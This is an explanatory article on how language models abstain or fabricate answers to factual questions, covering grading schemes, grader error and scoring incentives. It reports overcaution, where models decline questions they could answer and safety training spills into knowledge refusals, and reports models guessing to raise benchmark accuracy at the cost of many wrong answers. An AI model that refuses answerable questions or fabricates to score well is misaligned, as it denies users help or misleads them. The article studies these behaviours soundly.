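# Refusal-rate analysis: how often language models admit ignorance or fabricate, and how this varies with online documentation

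## What a refusal rate counts

Refusal-rate analysis measures how a language model responds to questions it cannot answer. A tester asks the model factual questions and counts the right answers, wrong answers and statements such as "I don't know". The tester then compares the counts for subjects that thousands of web pages describe with the counts for subjects that hardly any page mentions. "Refusal" here means declining to answer for lack of knowledge. The word is also used for declining to help with something dangerous, which causes some confusion in the literature.

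### Asking without documents

A large language model is a program that writes text a word or part of a word at a time. Its developers train it to predict the next word in a vast body of text, much of it from the web, by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. They don't enter facts by hand, but a model that has stored the capital of France can better predict the word after "The capital of France is", so training leaves many facts in the parameters.

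In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) tested how much T5, a family of Google models, could answer from memory. They trained the models further on questions paired with answers, then gave them new questions with no article to read and no way to search. They called this task "closed-book question answering", after exams for which students have to memorise the material. On TriviaQA, a set of questions from quiz-league websites, the version with 220 million parameters scored 29.1% and the version with 11 billion scored 50.1%. The researchers also warned that ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact.

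Researchers can test whether a model's facts come from its training text by removing them from that text. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters trained on ordinary text correctly answered 40.3% of the closed-book questions in a standard set, while the same kind of model trained on anonymised text correctly answered 3.8%. In the *NanoKnow* (2026) experiments, small models likewise did consistently better on questions whose answers their training data supported. If facts enter a model through text, the amount of text about a subject ought to affect how well the model answers questions about it.

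### Four outcomes

A closed-book question with one short answer can have four outcomes. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, illustrates them with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton and to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8.

- A reply of "24.8" is correct.
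- A reply of "25" is partly correct: accurate, but not at the level of detail that the question asked for.
- A reply of "28.0" is incorrect, because it contradicts the reference answer.
- A reply that the model is not certain of the value without checking a source is an abstention.

The grader that assigns these labels can be a person or a fixed rule, but now it is more often a second language model given the question, the reply and the reference answer. Some tests use fewer labels. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced OpenAI's widely used SimpleQA test, uses only "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted".

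A model may answer incorrectly because it mixed up two similar facts, repeated a mistake from a website, or made up the specifics. Only the last of these is fabrication. Graders can see only that an answer contradicts the reference, so they count incorrect answers, and a claim about fabrication needs further argument.

### "I can't" and "I won't"

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) give two example prompts in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. The first is a question about who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*. No such novel exists, so a good reply is an abstention, such as "I don't know of that novel." The second is a request for a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door. A model that declines this request may have plenty of information about locks, but its developers trained it to treat the request as harmful. This kind of policy refusal is not evidence of what information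 the model has.

Researchers differ on whether to separate kinds of refusal. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) define abstention as any refusal to answer, whether the reason lies in the question, the model's knowledge or human values. The taxonomy in *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) separates refusals where the model cannot answer from those where it should not. The broad definition is a poor fit for a study of what models know, because refusals caused by a stricter safety policy would be counted as admissions of ignorance.

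The wording of a reply does not always show whether the model lacks the answer or is withholding it. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built matched requests from templates such as "How can I find the phone number for" somebody. The person was either fictional, with no number to find, or real, with a private number that the model ought not to help find. The replies to the two requests can look nearly the same. Grading schemes sometimes merge them too. The instructions that Jackson and colleagues gave their grading model put refusals, empty replies and plain statements of ignorance under one label, "not attempted". This hardly matters for questions about the heating value of coke, but it could for medical or legal questions, where a model might decline out of caution about giving advice.

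### The museum and the choir

"When was the national museum founded?" and "When was the village choir founded?" are both easy to understand, and both have a four-digit year for an answer. But people have written much more about the museum. Its founding year appears in encyclopedias, guidebooks, newspaper anniversary articles and the museum's own pages, while the choir's may appear once, on a parish website, or nowhere online.

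Intuitively, we would expect a model to give the museum's year and reply "I don't know" about the choir. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) provides some evidence for a mechanism that works like this. The company's researchers examined the inner workings of one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found that it declines to answer by default. A circuit that makes the model state that it has insufficient information is on from the start, and a familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, switches it off. When asked about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, the model declined.

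More worryingly, the model may produce a year for the choir anyway. The same research shows one way this can happen. Sometimes the model recognises a person's name but knows nothing else about them. Recognising the name can still switch off the default refusal, and the model then generates something plausible but false. A choir named after a well-known saint might cause the same error, though the researchers tested the names of people, not choirs.

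OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a more general reason for worry. (A "hallucination" is a plausible but false statement from a model.) Models trained on enough text stop making spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model can't work one out if the text hardly ever mentions it. When asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, a popular chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong. Founding years are similar, since you can't tell from a choir's name when it was founded. Tests that count only right answers make the problem worse. A guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point and "I don't know" has none, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess.

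In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked 21 models about more than 60,000 terms and entities that do not exist, and so have no documentation, and found average hallucination rates as high as 86.7%. They argue that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones. That seems reasonable as a warning, though a real choir with one web page is not quite equivalent to an invented choir with none.

Abstentions and wrong answers can both increase as documentation thins. In a made-up example, a model knows the founding years of 80 out of 100 museums and 20 out of 100 choirs, and admits ignorance in half the cases where it doesn't know. It therefore abstains on 10 museums and 40 choirs, and gives wrong answers for the same numbers of each. Both counts rise because the model knows less about choirs, even though it is just as likely to admit ignorance when it doesn't know. Someone who looked only at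 the abstentions would conclude that the model becomes more modest as documentation thins, while someone who looked only at the errors would conclude that it becomes more reckless.

### Why the raw rate is ambiguous

So a refusal rate is hard to interpret on its own, as published results show. The figures below come from SimpleQA. None of the four models is current, but the pairs allow unusually clear comparisons.

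| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | Wei and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | Wei and colleagues |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | OpenAI |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | OpenAI |

The models in each pair answered nearly the same share of questions correctly. The one that abstained more gave fewer wrong answers, so it was plainly safer to ask. These results support reading a high refusal rate as honesty, but only to a point. Claude 3 Haiku declined three in four questions and still got about four in five of the rest wrong.

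A high refusal rate may equally reflect ignorance, as with the choirs. If two models are equally willing to admit ignorance, the one that has learned less will abstain more often. The same model will also abstain more often on a hard test than on an easy one.

A model may also be too cautious and decline questions it would have got right. The count of abstentions includes these cases but doesn't distinguish them. Wen and colleagues report that training a model on examples of "I don't know" can improve its abstention but can also make it decline too much. Safety training might also make a model decline more questions of knowledge. Son and colleagues compared the internal changes that accompany policy refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge in six models. They found that the changes largely overlap, and that signals of policy refusal carry over to questions of knowledge more strongly than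 the reverse. Users want selective abstention, where the model declines the questions it would get wrong and answers the rest. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, found that an instruction to abstain when appropriate raised the average score on one test, but the gain seemed to come from a general shift towards caution.

Refusal rates also depend on the prompt. Jackson and colleagues told every model that if it did not know the answer it should be clear about this, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Without that instruction, the same models would probably have abstained less often. Wording can have a very large effect. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested prompts that told models to abstain when their confidence fell below a stated threshold. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Google's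 Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and only 34.4% of the time on average above that. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With the threshold at 100%, 13 of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80%.

Earlier turns in a conversation also affect the abstention rate. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a user's insistence on a claim raised gpt-oss's rate by 41.3 percentage points when the supplied evidence was neutral. A confident statement in an earlier assistant turn lowered another model's rate by 31.9 points. Part of the gpt-oss increase may be an artefact, because a model that cannot confirm a claim as required may reply that it is unable to answer, which the grading rule counts as an abstention.

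For these reasons, testers report the refusal rate alongside other figures, usually the hallucination rate, which is the share of incorrect answers among all replies that were not correct. The hallucination rate is also insufficient on its own, because a model that declined every question would score zero. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 currently has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

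### Two meanings of "retrieval failure"

When a model fails on the choir, people often attribute it to a "retrieval failure". The phrase can refer to two different problems, which need different fixes. Roberts and colleagues used the verb both ways in 2020, writing that their model had to "retrieve" information from its own parameters, while rival systems "retrieved" answers from an external collection of text. In work on models with search tools, retrieval nearly always means finding documents.

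"Recall" here means producing a fact from the model's parameters, and "search" means finding it in documents. Recall needs its own term because a model can hold a fact and still not produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given text like that in which it probably learned it, such as the passage leading up to the fact in a Wikipedia article. The strongest models tested had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without writing out their reasoning before answering. All the facts came from Wikipedia, so the 95–98% figure does not show how much models encode about poorly documented subjects such as village choirs.

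Suppose the choir's founding year appears only on one page of a parish website. If the model never learned the year, that is a knowledge failure, and rephrasing the question will not help. If the model can complete the page's sentence about the year but cannot answer a direct question, that is a recall failure. If it has a search tool but does not use it, opens the wrong page, or misses the year on the right page, that is a search failure. Any of the three can lead to "I don't know" or a made-up date.

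## Telling admitted ignorance from fabrication

To count abstentions, somebody has to decide whether each reply is one. "I don't know" is easy to classify. But models often write several sentences when a year would be enough, and a reply such as "I'm not certain, though the choir probably began in the 1980s" could count as an abstention, a wrong answer or a partly right one. Testers settle such cases with written rules, which differ enough to change the results.

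### From three labels to finer ones

SimpleQA (2024) gave "not attempted" its own label, and several later schemes copy it. Wei and colleagues illustrate the labels by asking which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup (the answer is Wout Weghorst).

- A correct reply contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. Extra detail, such as the minute of the goal, does no harm.
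- An incorrect reply contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively. Naming Weghorst and adding that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect.
- A reply is "not attempted" if it leaves out some or all of the reference answer but contradicts none of it. "I don't know" fits, and so does advice to look it up online.

The definition of "not attempted" doesn't mention ignorance, so vague replies, blank replies and policy refusals can all end up there alongside honest abstentions.

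Later testers kept the three labels but adjusted the rules. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the test down to 1,000 cleaner questions. To find replies that were hard to grade, the researchers had the original grader label each reply ten times, with its randomness turned up, and then read the replies on which the labels disagreed most. The labels were inconsistent for approximate numbers, correct answers with extra information, claims that the information doesn't exist, and soft refusals that don't explicitly say "I don't know". The researchers rewrote the grading instructions to deal with these cases.

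*KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025), a test of 938 questions about Korean culture, is stricter and counts only an explicit refusal or statement of ignorance as "not attempted". *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has a fourth label, "unknown", for replies that the grader cannot confidently match with the reference answer. Artificial Analysis has a label for partly correct replies.

### Hard cases

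Suppose the village choir was founded in 1987 and one parish web page gives the year. The table shows the labels various replies should get under the published definitions, though a grader won't always apply those definitions faithfully.

| Reply | Wei and colleagues | Haas and colleagues | Ko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but 1987" | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "I'm not sure, but 1978" | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
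| "Either 1978 or 1987" | Incorrect | Not attempted | Incorrect |
| "Some time in the 1980s" | Not attempted | Not attempted | Incorrect |
| "There is no record of this choir" | Not attempted | Not attempted | Incorrect |
| "I don't know, but it began with forty singers" (it began with twelve) | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| A blank reply | Not attempted | Not attempted | Incorrect |
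| A policy refusal | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not attempted |

All three schemes grade only the year and ignore the "I'm not sure". That seems right for a test of knowledge, since the user gets a year either way, but it gives the model no credit for the warning. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), raters score the content of a hedged answer, then separately record whether the wording was hedged ("might"), qualified ("likely") or assertive ("definitely"). Jung and Gonen use a looser rule for their invented terms. They tell the grading model to count a reply as an abstention if it shows "sufficient uncertainty", so a tentative false date that is an error on SimpleQA could count as an abstention on PhantomBench.

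Haas and colleagues changed the rule for replies with two candidate answers so that a model wouldn't gain by listing guesses. Their rule grades these replies "not attempted", which earns no marks for accuracy but also doesn't count as an error. Anyone who reads "not attempted" as an admission of ignorance will therefore be too generous to a model that lists guesses.

Even within one grading scheme, answers that are less specific than the question requires are hard to classify. When a question asks for the names of Barack Obama's two daughters, SimpleQA's instructions count "Malia" alone as incorrect, presumably because it implies that he has only one daughter. Giving "Malia" and admitting to not knowing the other name counts as not attempted. By the same logic, "the 1980s" is not attempted, because it doesn't claim to be a full answer. The grader may be harsher in practice. Wei and colleagues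 had a person answer 1,000 of the questions to check the data, and the grader failed some replies that gave only a year when the question asked for a month and year.

Graders need a rule for how close a numerical answer must be to count as correct. SimpleQA's original instructions require a number to be right to the last significant figure of the reference answer. Haas and colleagues instead added an acceptable range to each numerical reference answer. Small counts must be exact, medium quantities can be off by about 1% either way, and very large ones by about 5%. With these ranges, a reply that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019 changed from incorrect to correct, as the reference answer is 8,282. The new ranges alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1-score, a combined measure of accuracy, from 56.5% to 58.4%.

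Denials matter most when comparing well-documented subjects with poorly documented ones. "There is no record of this choir" is a claim about the world, and here it is false, so Ko and colleagues count it as an error. Haas and colleagues added a similar reply ("I cannot find any information about...") to the grader's examples of "not attempted". A statement that the choir doesn't exist would probably be marked incorrect under either scheme, since both mark "Barack Obama does not have any children" as incorrect. A model is presumably more likely to deny the existence of an obscure choir than of a national museum. If so, the same replies would add errors to the poorly documented group under Ko and colleagues' rule and abstentions under Haas and colleagues' rule. I expect a separate label for denials would be more informative than either. When the subject is invented, the denial is true, and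 Jung and Gonen count it as an abstention.

A model may also abstain and then say something false. SimpleQA's grader marks such a reply as incorrect only if the falsehood contradicts the reference answer, so the forty singers don't count against the model. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions from various models to check how often this happens. Of these, 23 made specific claims about related subjects, and 11 of those 23 (17.2% of all 64) contained hallucinated information. In one example, Qwen 3 8B correctly doubted that there had been a "Delta Air train crash", then described a plane in Atlanta that a train derailment had supposedly grounded. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 28%. Even 10% would be a problem for anyone who treats an abstention as a safe reply.

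Blank and truncated replies are a bigger problem for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer and can hit a length limit first. Jung and Gonen excluded unfinished replies from their results. At its medium reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B finished only 24.5% of its replies to "where" questions about invented terms, and it failed to abstain in 43.9% of those. Counting the unfinished replies as abstentions would have lowered the failure rate to 10.8%. Neither figure describes the model well, because the finished replies may come from unusual questions and an unfinished reply is not an admission of ignorance. Studies should therefore report the completion rate alongside the failure rate.

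Policy refusals fall under "not attempted" in all three schemes. Comparing refusal rates across subjects can reveal them when the wording of the refusals doesn't. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) found that Google's Gemma-4-12B refused 52–64% of questions about real Polish athletes, writers and musicians but only 3% of questions about cities. Brzezinka attributed the gap to a policy of caution about biographies.

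### Five kinds of abstention

Even clear abstentions differ in what they admit. Jung and Gonen sort them into five kinds. The illustrative examples below use "entermolecule chemistry", one of the benchmark's invented terms.

| Kind | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Says that it doesn't know or can't confirm that the thing exists | "I have no information about entermolecule chemistry." |
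| Alternative | Assumes a typing error and describes something similar | "You may mean macromolecular chemistry, which studies..." |
| Context | Asks for more information | "Where did you come across this term?" |
| Decompose | Takes the name apart and guesses | "It seems to combine 'enteric' and 'molecule', so it could involve..." |
| Presume | Avoids the question but treats the thing as real | "Entermolecule chemistry has no single date of origin." |

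Only "uncertainty" is clearly an admission of ignorance. A request for context may be one, or it may be a sensible response to an ambiguous name. "Decompose" is an educated guess with a warning attached. "Presume" seems to me misplaced for invented terms, because such a reply accepts that the term is real, which is the mistake the benchmark is meant to catch.

Objecting to the question makes more sense when the subject is real. Jung and Gonen found a larger share of "presume" replies for common concepts than for rare or invented ones, and suggest that the model often judges the question inapplicable. For example, a common medical term may have no place of origin. Such a reply is weak evidence of whether the model knows the term. Comparing a model's abstention rates on questions about a museum and a choir could therefore mean comparing objections to the question with admissions of ignorance.

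Many replies fit more than one category, so the grading model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to pick the best fit. When the researchers checked the model against human annotators, they tested the simpler decision of whether a reply abstained at all.

### Why "incorrect" is wider than "fabricated"

The label "incorrect" doesn't show where a false year such as 1978 came from. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, tried to find out by searching the text on which models train. HALOGEN is a set of 10,923 prompts covering nine tasks, from writing code to summarising news, and the researchers ran it on 14 models. They divide errors into three types:

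- Type A: the correct fact was in the training data, but the model still got it wrong. The parish page was there, say, and the model misremembered 1987 as 1978.
- Type B: the training data contained the false fact, or a true one that the model took out of context. Perhaps a local history site had the wrong year, or 1978 was when the church bought its organ.
- Type C: neither the correct fact nor the false one was there. The researchers call this fabrication.

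To assign a type, a researcher isolates the false claim, finds the correct fact in a reliable source, and searches the training text for both. An error can be both type A and type B if the training text contains both the false claim and the correct fact.

The results varied greatly by task. When models wrote programs that called for non-existent software packages, 21 of Llama-3-70B's 29 package names and 28 of OLMo's 73 appeared in the web text searched. Some belonged to a file inside someone's own project and others to a package that no longer existed. These are type B errors, because the model repeated a real name where it didn't work. When models gave the wrong university for a US senator, the right one was often in the text searched for the Llama models, which makes those errors type A. Type B errors were rare for supposed meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped,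 such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, because the two names rarely appeared in the same document.

The meetings also show a weakness in the scheme. Ravichander and colleagues counted a false meeting as type A if the training text gave both people's names with their birth and death dates, since the model could have worked out that they never met. But the model still made up the meeting, which is fabrication in the ordinary sense, and a count of type C errors would not include it. Finding the right fact in the training text also doesn't show that the model learned it, so a type A error is not necessarily a case of misremembering, even though that is the natural reading.

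The search looks for facts roughly as the model stated them, so it may miss a fact that the text only implies. A match also doesn't prove that a document caused an error. Proving that would require retraining the model without the document, and the researchers leave such causal tests to future work.

The method is much weaker for closed models, whose developers don't release the training data. Of the eight models in the software analysis, only OLMo had public training data. Ravichander and colleagues used C4, a public web collection, as a likely source for the Llama models, and another, OpenWebText, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found 13 of GPT-4's 25 non-existent packages in OpenWebText. Type B is a reasonable guess for those 13, because GPT-4 may well have been trained on the same text. The other 12 remain unexplained, because type C requires the fact to be absent from all of the model's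 training data, and nobody outside OpenAI can check that. A tester of a closed model can therefore report wrong answers with some confidence but can rarely say how many were fabrications. Questions about invented subjects are the main exception, because there is no true fact for the model to misremember.

### Phrase lists, model judges and people

The simplest grader is a phrase list. A program searches each reply for set wordings such as "I have no information about" and counts a match as an abstention. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses any wording not on the list. A language-model judge handles unexpected wording better and can compare the reply with the reference answer. Human graders are slow and expensive, and researchers mostly use them to check the other two methods.

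| Comparison | Items | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge and researchers, on SimpleQA's three labels | 300 | 298 of 300 | Wei and colleagues |
| Model judge and four annotators, on whether a reply abstains | 120 | Winning rate 1.00 | Jung and Gonen |
| Model judge and researchers, on whether a reply refuses to confirm a false meeting | 100 | 83% | Ravichander and colleagues |
| Phrase list and model judge, on whether a reply refuses | 4,800 | 0.99 | Brzezinka |
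| Two people, on correct, incorrect or abstained | 120 | 92.5% | *Wrong with Confidence* |

These figures aren't directly comparable, and some are less impressive than they look. Jung and Gonen left out one annotator at a time and tested whether the judge matched the other three about as well as that person did, with some allowance for the judge being cheaper. The "winning rate" of 1.00 means that the judge passed this test against all four annotators, not that it always agreed with them. This is good evidence that the judge could stand in for one of these annotators, who were graduate students, but it doesn't give an error rate.

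The 0.99 agreement is inflated for a different reason, which is that most replies were not refusals. Brzezinka tested four models on questions about real Polish people and places, and three never refused. The phrase list found 533 refusals in the 4,800 replies, all from Gemma-4-12B, so a grader that labelled every reply "not a refusal" would have agreed with it 89% of the time. The judge's count of 542 refusals from Gemma is more reassuring because it is close to 533. Still, a 1% disagreement over 4,800 replies is about 48 replies, or nearly a tenth of the number of refusals. In a separate check of 60 replies, another model agreed with the list on 95%, but no person audited the labels.

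The same study shows that a capable judge can grade badly when given the wrong instructions. Brzezinka first had Claude Opus 4.8 mark replies only as factually correct or incorrect, with no label for refusals, and it marked many refusals as correct. The paper puts the share at about 88%, but counts in a footnote (327 out of 543) imply 60%. On those labels, Gemma was wrong about 60% of the entities. Among the entities it actually answered questions about, the error rate was 90%. When a second judge, GPT-5.2, graded a sample of 960 replies from all four models, the two judges agreed least on Gemma's.

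People don't always agree either. In *Wrong with Confidence*, two of the researchers scored the same 120 replies for correctness and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.853, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their first attempt at scoring how much uncertainty the wording expressed reached only 0.498. They reread the definitions, scored those replies again and agreed completely. This suggests that they had understood the definitions differently, which is easy to do when a plain statement with no hedge counts as "qualified" rather than "assertive". A model judge might have misread the same definitions, with no second rater to reveal the problem.

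Repeated grading is a partial substitute. *The FACTS Leaderboard* averages three grades from Gemini 2.5 Pro for every reply, which reduces the effect of random errors. Averaging can't correct a judge that misreads a certain kind of denial the same way every time.

### Correcting for grader error

A grader that is nearly always right can still distort the measured rate of incorrect answers. When the SimpleQA researchers had a person answer 1,000 of their questions, the grader marked 56 answers as incorrect, but 15 of those turned out to be fine. The grader misjudged only about 1.6% of the good answers, but there were so many good answers that these mistakes made up over a quarter of the answers it marked incorrect.

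Grader errors can inflate the measured abstention rate when abstentions are rare. A grader's sensitivity is the share of true abstentions that it labels as abstentions, and its specificity is the share of all other replies that it labels as something else. Suppose a model abstains on 100 of 1,000 questions, and the grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%. The grader will catch 95 of the abstentions but also count 27 of the 900 other replies as abstentions, giving a measured rate of 12.2% instead of 10%.

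Suppose that in another domain, perhaps local history, the model hedges a lot and the grader mistakes more of its hedged answers for abstentions, so specificity drops to 90%. The model still abstains on 100 of 1,000 questions, but the grader now mislabels 90 other replies as abstentions, and the observed abstention rate is 18.5%. The two domains appear to differ by 6.3 percentage points even though the model abstains equally often in both.

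In general:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first domain, the corrected rate is (0.122 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.092 ÷ 0.92 = 10%. For local history, it is 0.085 ÷ 0.85, also 10%. Using the first domain's specificity for local history would give 16.8% and widen the false gap between the domains from 6.3 to 6.8 points. The tester therefore needs a hand-labelled sample from each domain, and from each documentation level if models hedge more about obscure subjects.

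Those samples have to be fairly large. If people check 100 replies that aren't abstentions and find that the grader labelled 97 correctly, its true specificity could plausibly be from about 91.5% to 99%. With an observed rate of 12.2% and the sensitivity fixed at 95%, the corrected rate could then be from about 4% to 12%. With 1,000 checked replies and the same share correct, the range narrows to roughly 9% to 11%. Most of the checks in the table above used 120 items or fewer, which is enough to identify a very inaccurate grader but not to support a claim that two domains differ by a few percentage points.

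## Abstention rates, hallucination rates and their denominators

Grading produces four counts for each domain: correct answers (*c*), partly correct answers (*p*), incorrect answers (*i*) and abstentions (*a*). Published rates use different denominators, and the choice can change which of two domains looks worse.

| Figure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c ÷ (c + p + i + a) | Share of all questions that the model gets right |
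| Abstention rate | a ÷ (c + p + i + a) | Share of all questions on which it abstains |
| Error rate among attempted answers | i ÷ (c + p + i) | How often an answer is wrong, once the model gives one |
| Hallucination rate | i ÷ (p + i + a) | How often the model answers wrongly when it doesn't answer correctly |
| Omniscience Index | 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a) | Right answers minus wrong answers, per 100 questions |

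The hallucination rate and the index follow the definitions Jackson and colleagues give for AA-Omniscience. For tests with no label for partly correct answers, *p* is zero.

### Four made-up domains

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 questions in each of four domains, and no answer is partly correct.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 200 | 600 | 100 |
| Abstained | 100 | 400 | 300 | 300 |
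| Incorrect | 100 | 400 | 100 | 600 |
| Abstention rate | 10% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Error rate among attempted answers | 11% | 67% | 14% | 86% |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 50% | 25% | 67% |
| Omniscience Index | 70 | −20 | 50 | −50 |

Domains A and B have the same proportions as the earlier museum and choir examples, respectively. The abstention rate is four times as high in B, but the hallucination rate is 50% in both, because the model abstains on half the questions it doesn't get right. B is still less safe for a user, since two in three of the answers the model gives there are wrong, compared with one in nine in A. The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it lacks the right one, while the error rate among attempted answers measures how often the answers a user receives are wrong.

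The model was more cautious in domain C than in domain D, even though its abstention rate was the same in both. It abstained on 300 of the 400 questions it didn't get right in C, compared with 300 of 900 in D.

The hallucination rate is also flawed, because it counts every abstention as a question the model couldn't have answered, so needless abstentions lower it just as much as warranted ones. Suppose the model could have answered 200 of its 300 abstentions in C correctly. Then only 200 questions were beyond it, and it answered 100 of those wrongly, which is 50% rather than 25%.

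Partly correct answers also lower the hallucination rate, since they count in the denominator but not the numerator. If a lenient grader marked 50 of A's wrong answers "partly correct", the rate in A would fall from 50% to 25% with no change in what the model wrote.

Some sources define the hallucination rate differently. OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for the share of all questions answered wrongly, which would be 10% in A. On the SimpleQA figures given earlier, gpt-5-thinking-mini has a rate of 26% by that definition and 33% by the one in the table above. For o4-mini, the two figures are 75% and 99%. Rates from different companies are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

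### When a guess pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention, and takes away *k* points for a wrong answer. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right, it is worth this many points on average:

q − k(1 − q)

An abstention is worth zero, so answering pays when the expression is above zero, which rearranges to:

q > k ÷ (1 + k)

With no penalty for wrong answers, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. The 2025 preprint from OpenAI mistakenly pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2. Human exams have long used such penalties, and the preprint lists India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples.

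The Omniscience Index has a penalty of 1, so a model maximises its score by answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong. Suppose the model in domain B stopped abstaining and guessed on those 400 questions, getting 10% of them right. Its accuracy would rise from 20% to 24%, but its index would fall from −20 to −52.

SimpleQA's F-score falls between the two. It combines accuracy with the share of attempted answers that are right, and equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of questions asked and questions attempted. One more answer raises the F-score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. Domain B has an F-score of 0.25, so guessing there helps the score at any confidence above 12.5%. A model that knows little therefore has more reason to guess than a model that knows a lot, which is the wrong incentive for poorly documented subjects.

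### Does right-or-wrong grading make models guess?

The best-known case against grading by accuracy alone comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The paper also has a theorem about facts that appear only once in the training text, but its argument about grading stands apart from that and has roughly four steps:

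1. The benchmarks that developers watch most closely give no credit for abstaining.
2. On such benchmarks, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining.
3. Developers choose models and training methods by these scores.
4. Developers therefore end up with models that guess, and would get models that guess less if the main benchmarks changed their scoring.

The researchers based the claim about benchmarks on a review of ten from popular leaderboards, including tests of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Nine score replies as right or wrong. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies to real user chats out of 10, and the instructions suggest that "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 while a reply with factual errors could earn 5 or 6. The claim therefore holds up well for headline scores, at least as of mid-2025. It is less clear how much each benchmark matters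 for factual questions. SWE-bench, for example, tests models on writing software patches, and a failed patch isn't much like a made-up birthday. One of the leaderboards belongs to a larger collection that includes tests where "I don't know" is sometimes the right answer, though those get less attention.

The proof of the claim about expected scores extends the earlier birthday example to any question with a finite number of possible replies. At least one reply must have some chance of being right, so giving that reply has a higher expected score than abstaining.

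The proof doesn't show how much a model gains by guessing, and for a birthday it would gain almost nothing, but an experiment with GPT-5-mini gives a better idea. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the model got 16.0% of SimpleQA right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. When the prompt said that only correct answers would earn credit, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, but that was enough to put it ahead of o4-mini, which scored 20.6% without the instruction and 20.2% with it. Accuracy treats wrong answers and abstentions alike, so it rose by 5.8 points even though wrong answers rose by 55.9 points.

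The claim about developers' choices has the least direct support. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google publish results for many of these benchmarks when they release models. They also tested whether a simple fix for hallucination would look good to a developer who checked only accuracy. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one; otherwise it abstains. The table gives average scores on SimpleQA, with no scoring rule in the prompt.

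| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with fix | Score with penalty of 1 | Same score with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The fix lowers accuracy and raises the penalised score for all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. This is evidence of an incentive, but it doesn't show how developers respond to it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, and Kalai and colleagues themselves say hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models. Both happened while accuracy dominated the leaderboards, so other pressures must also influence developers.

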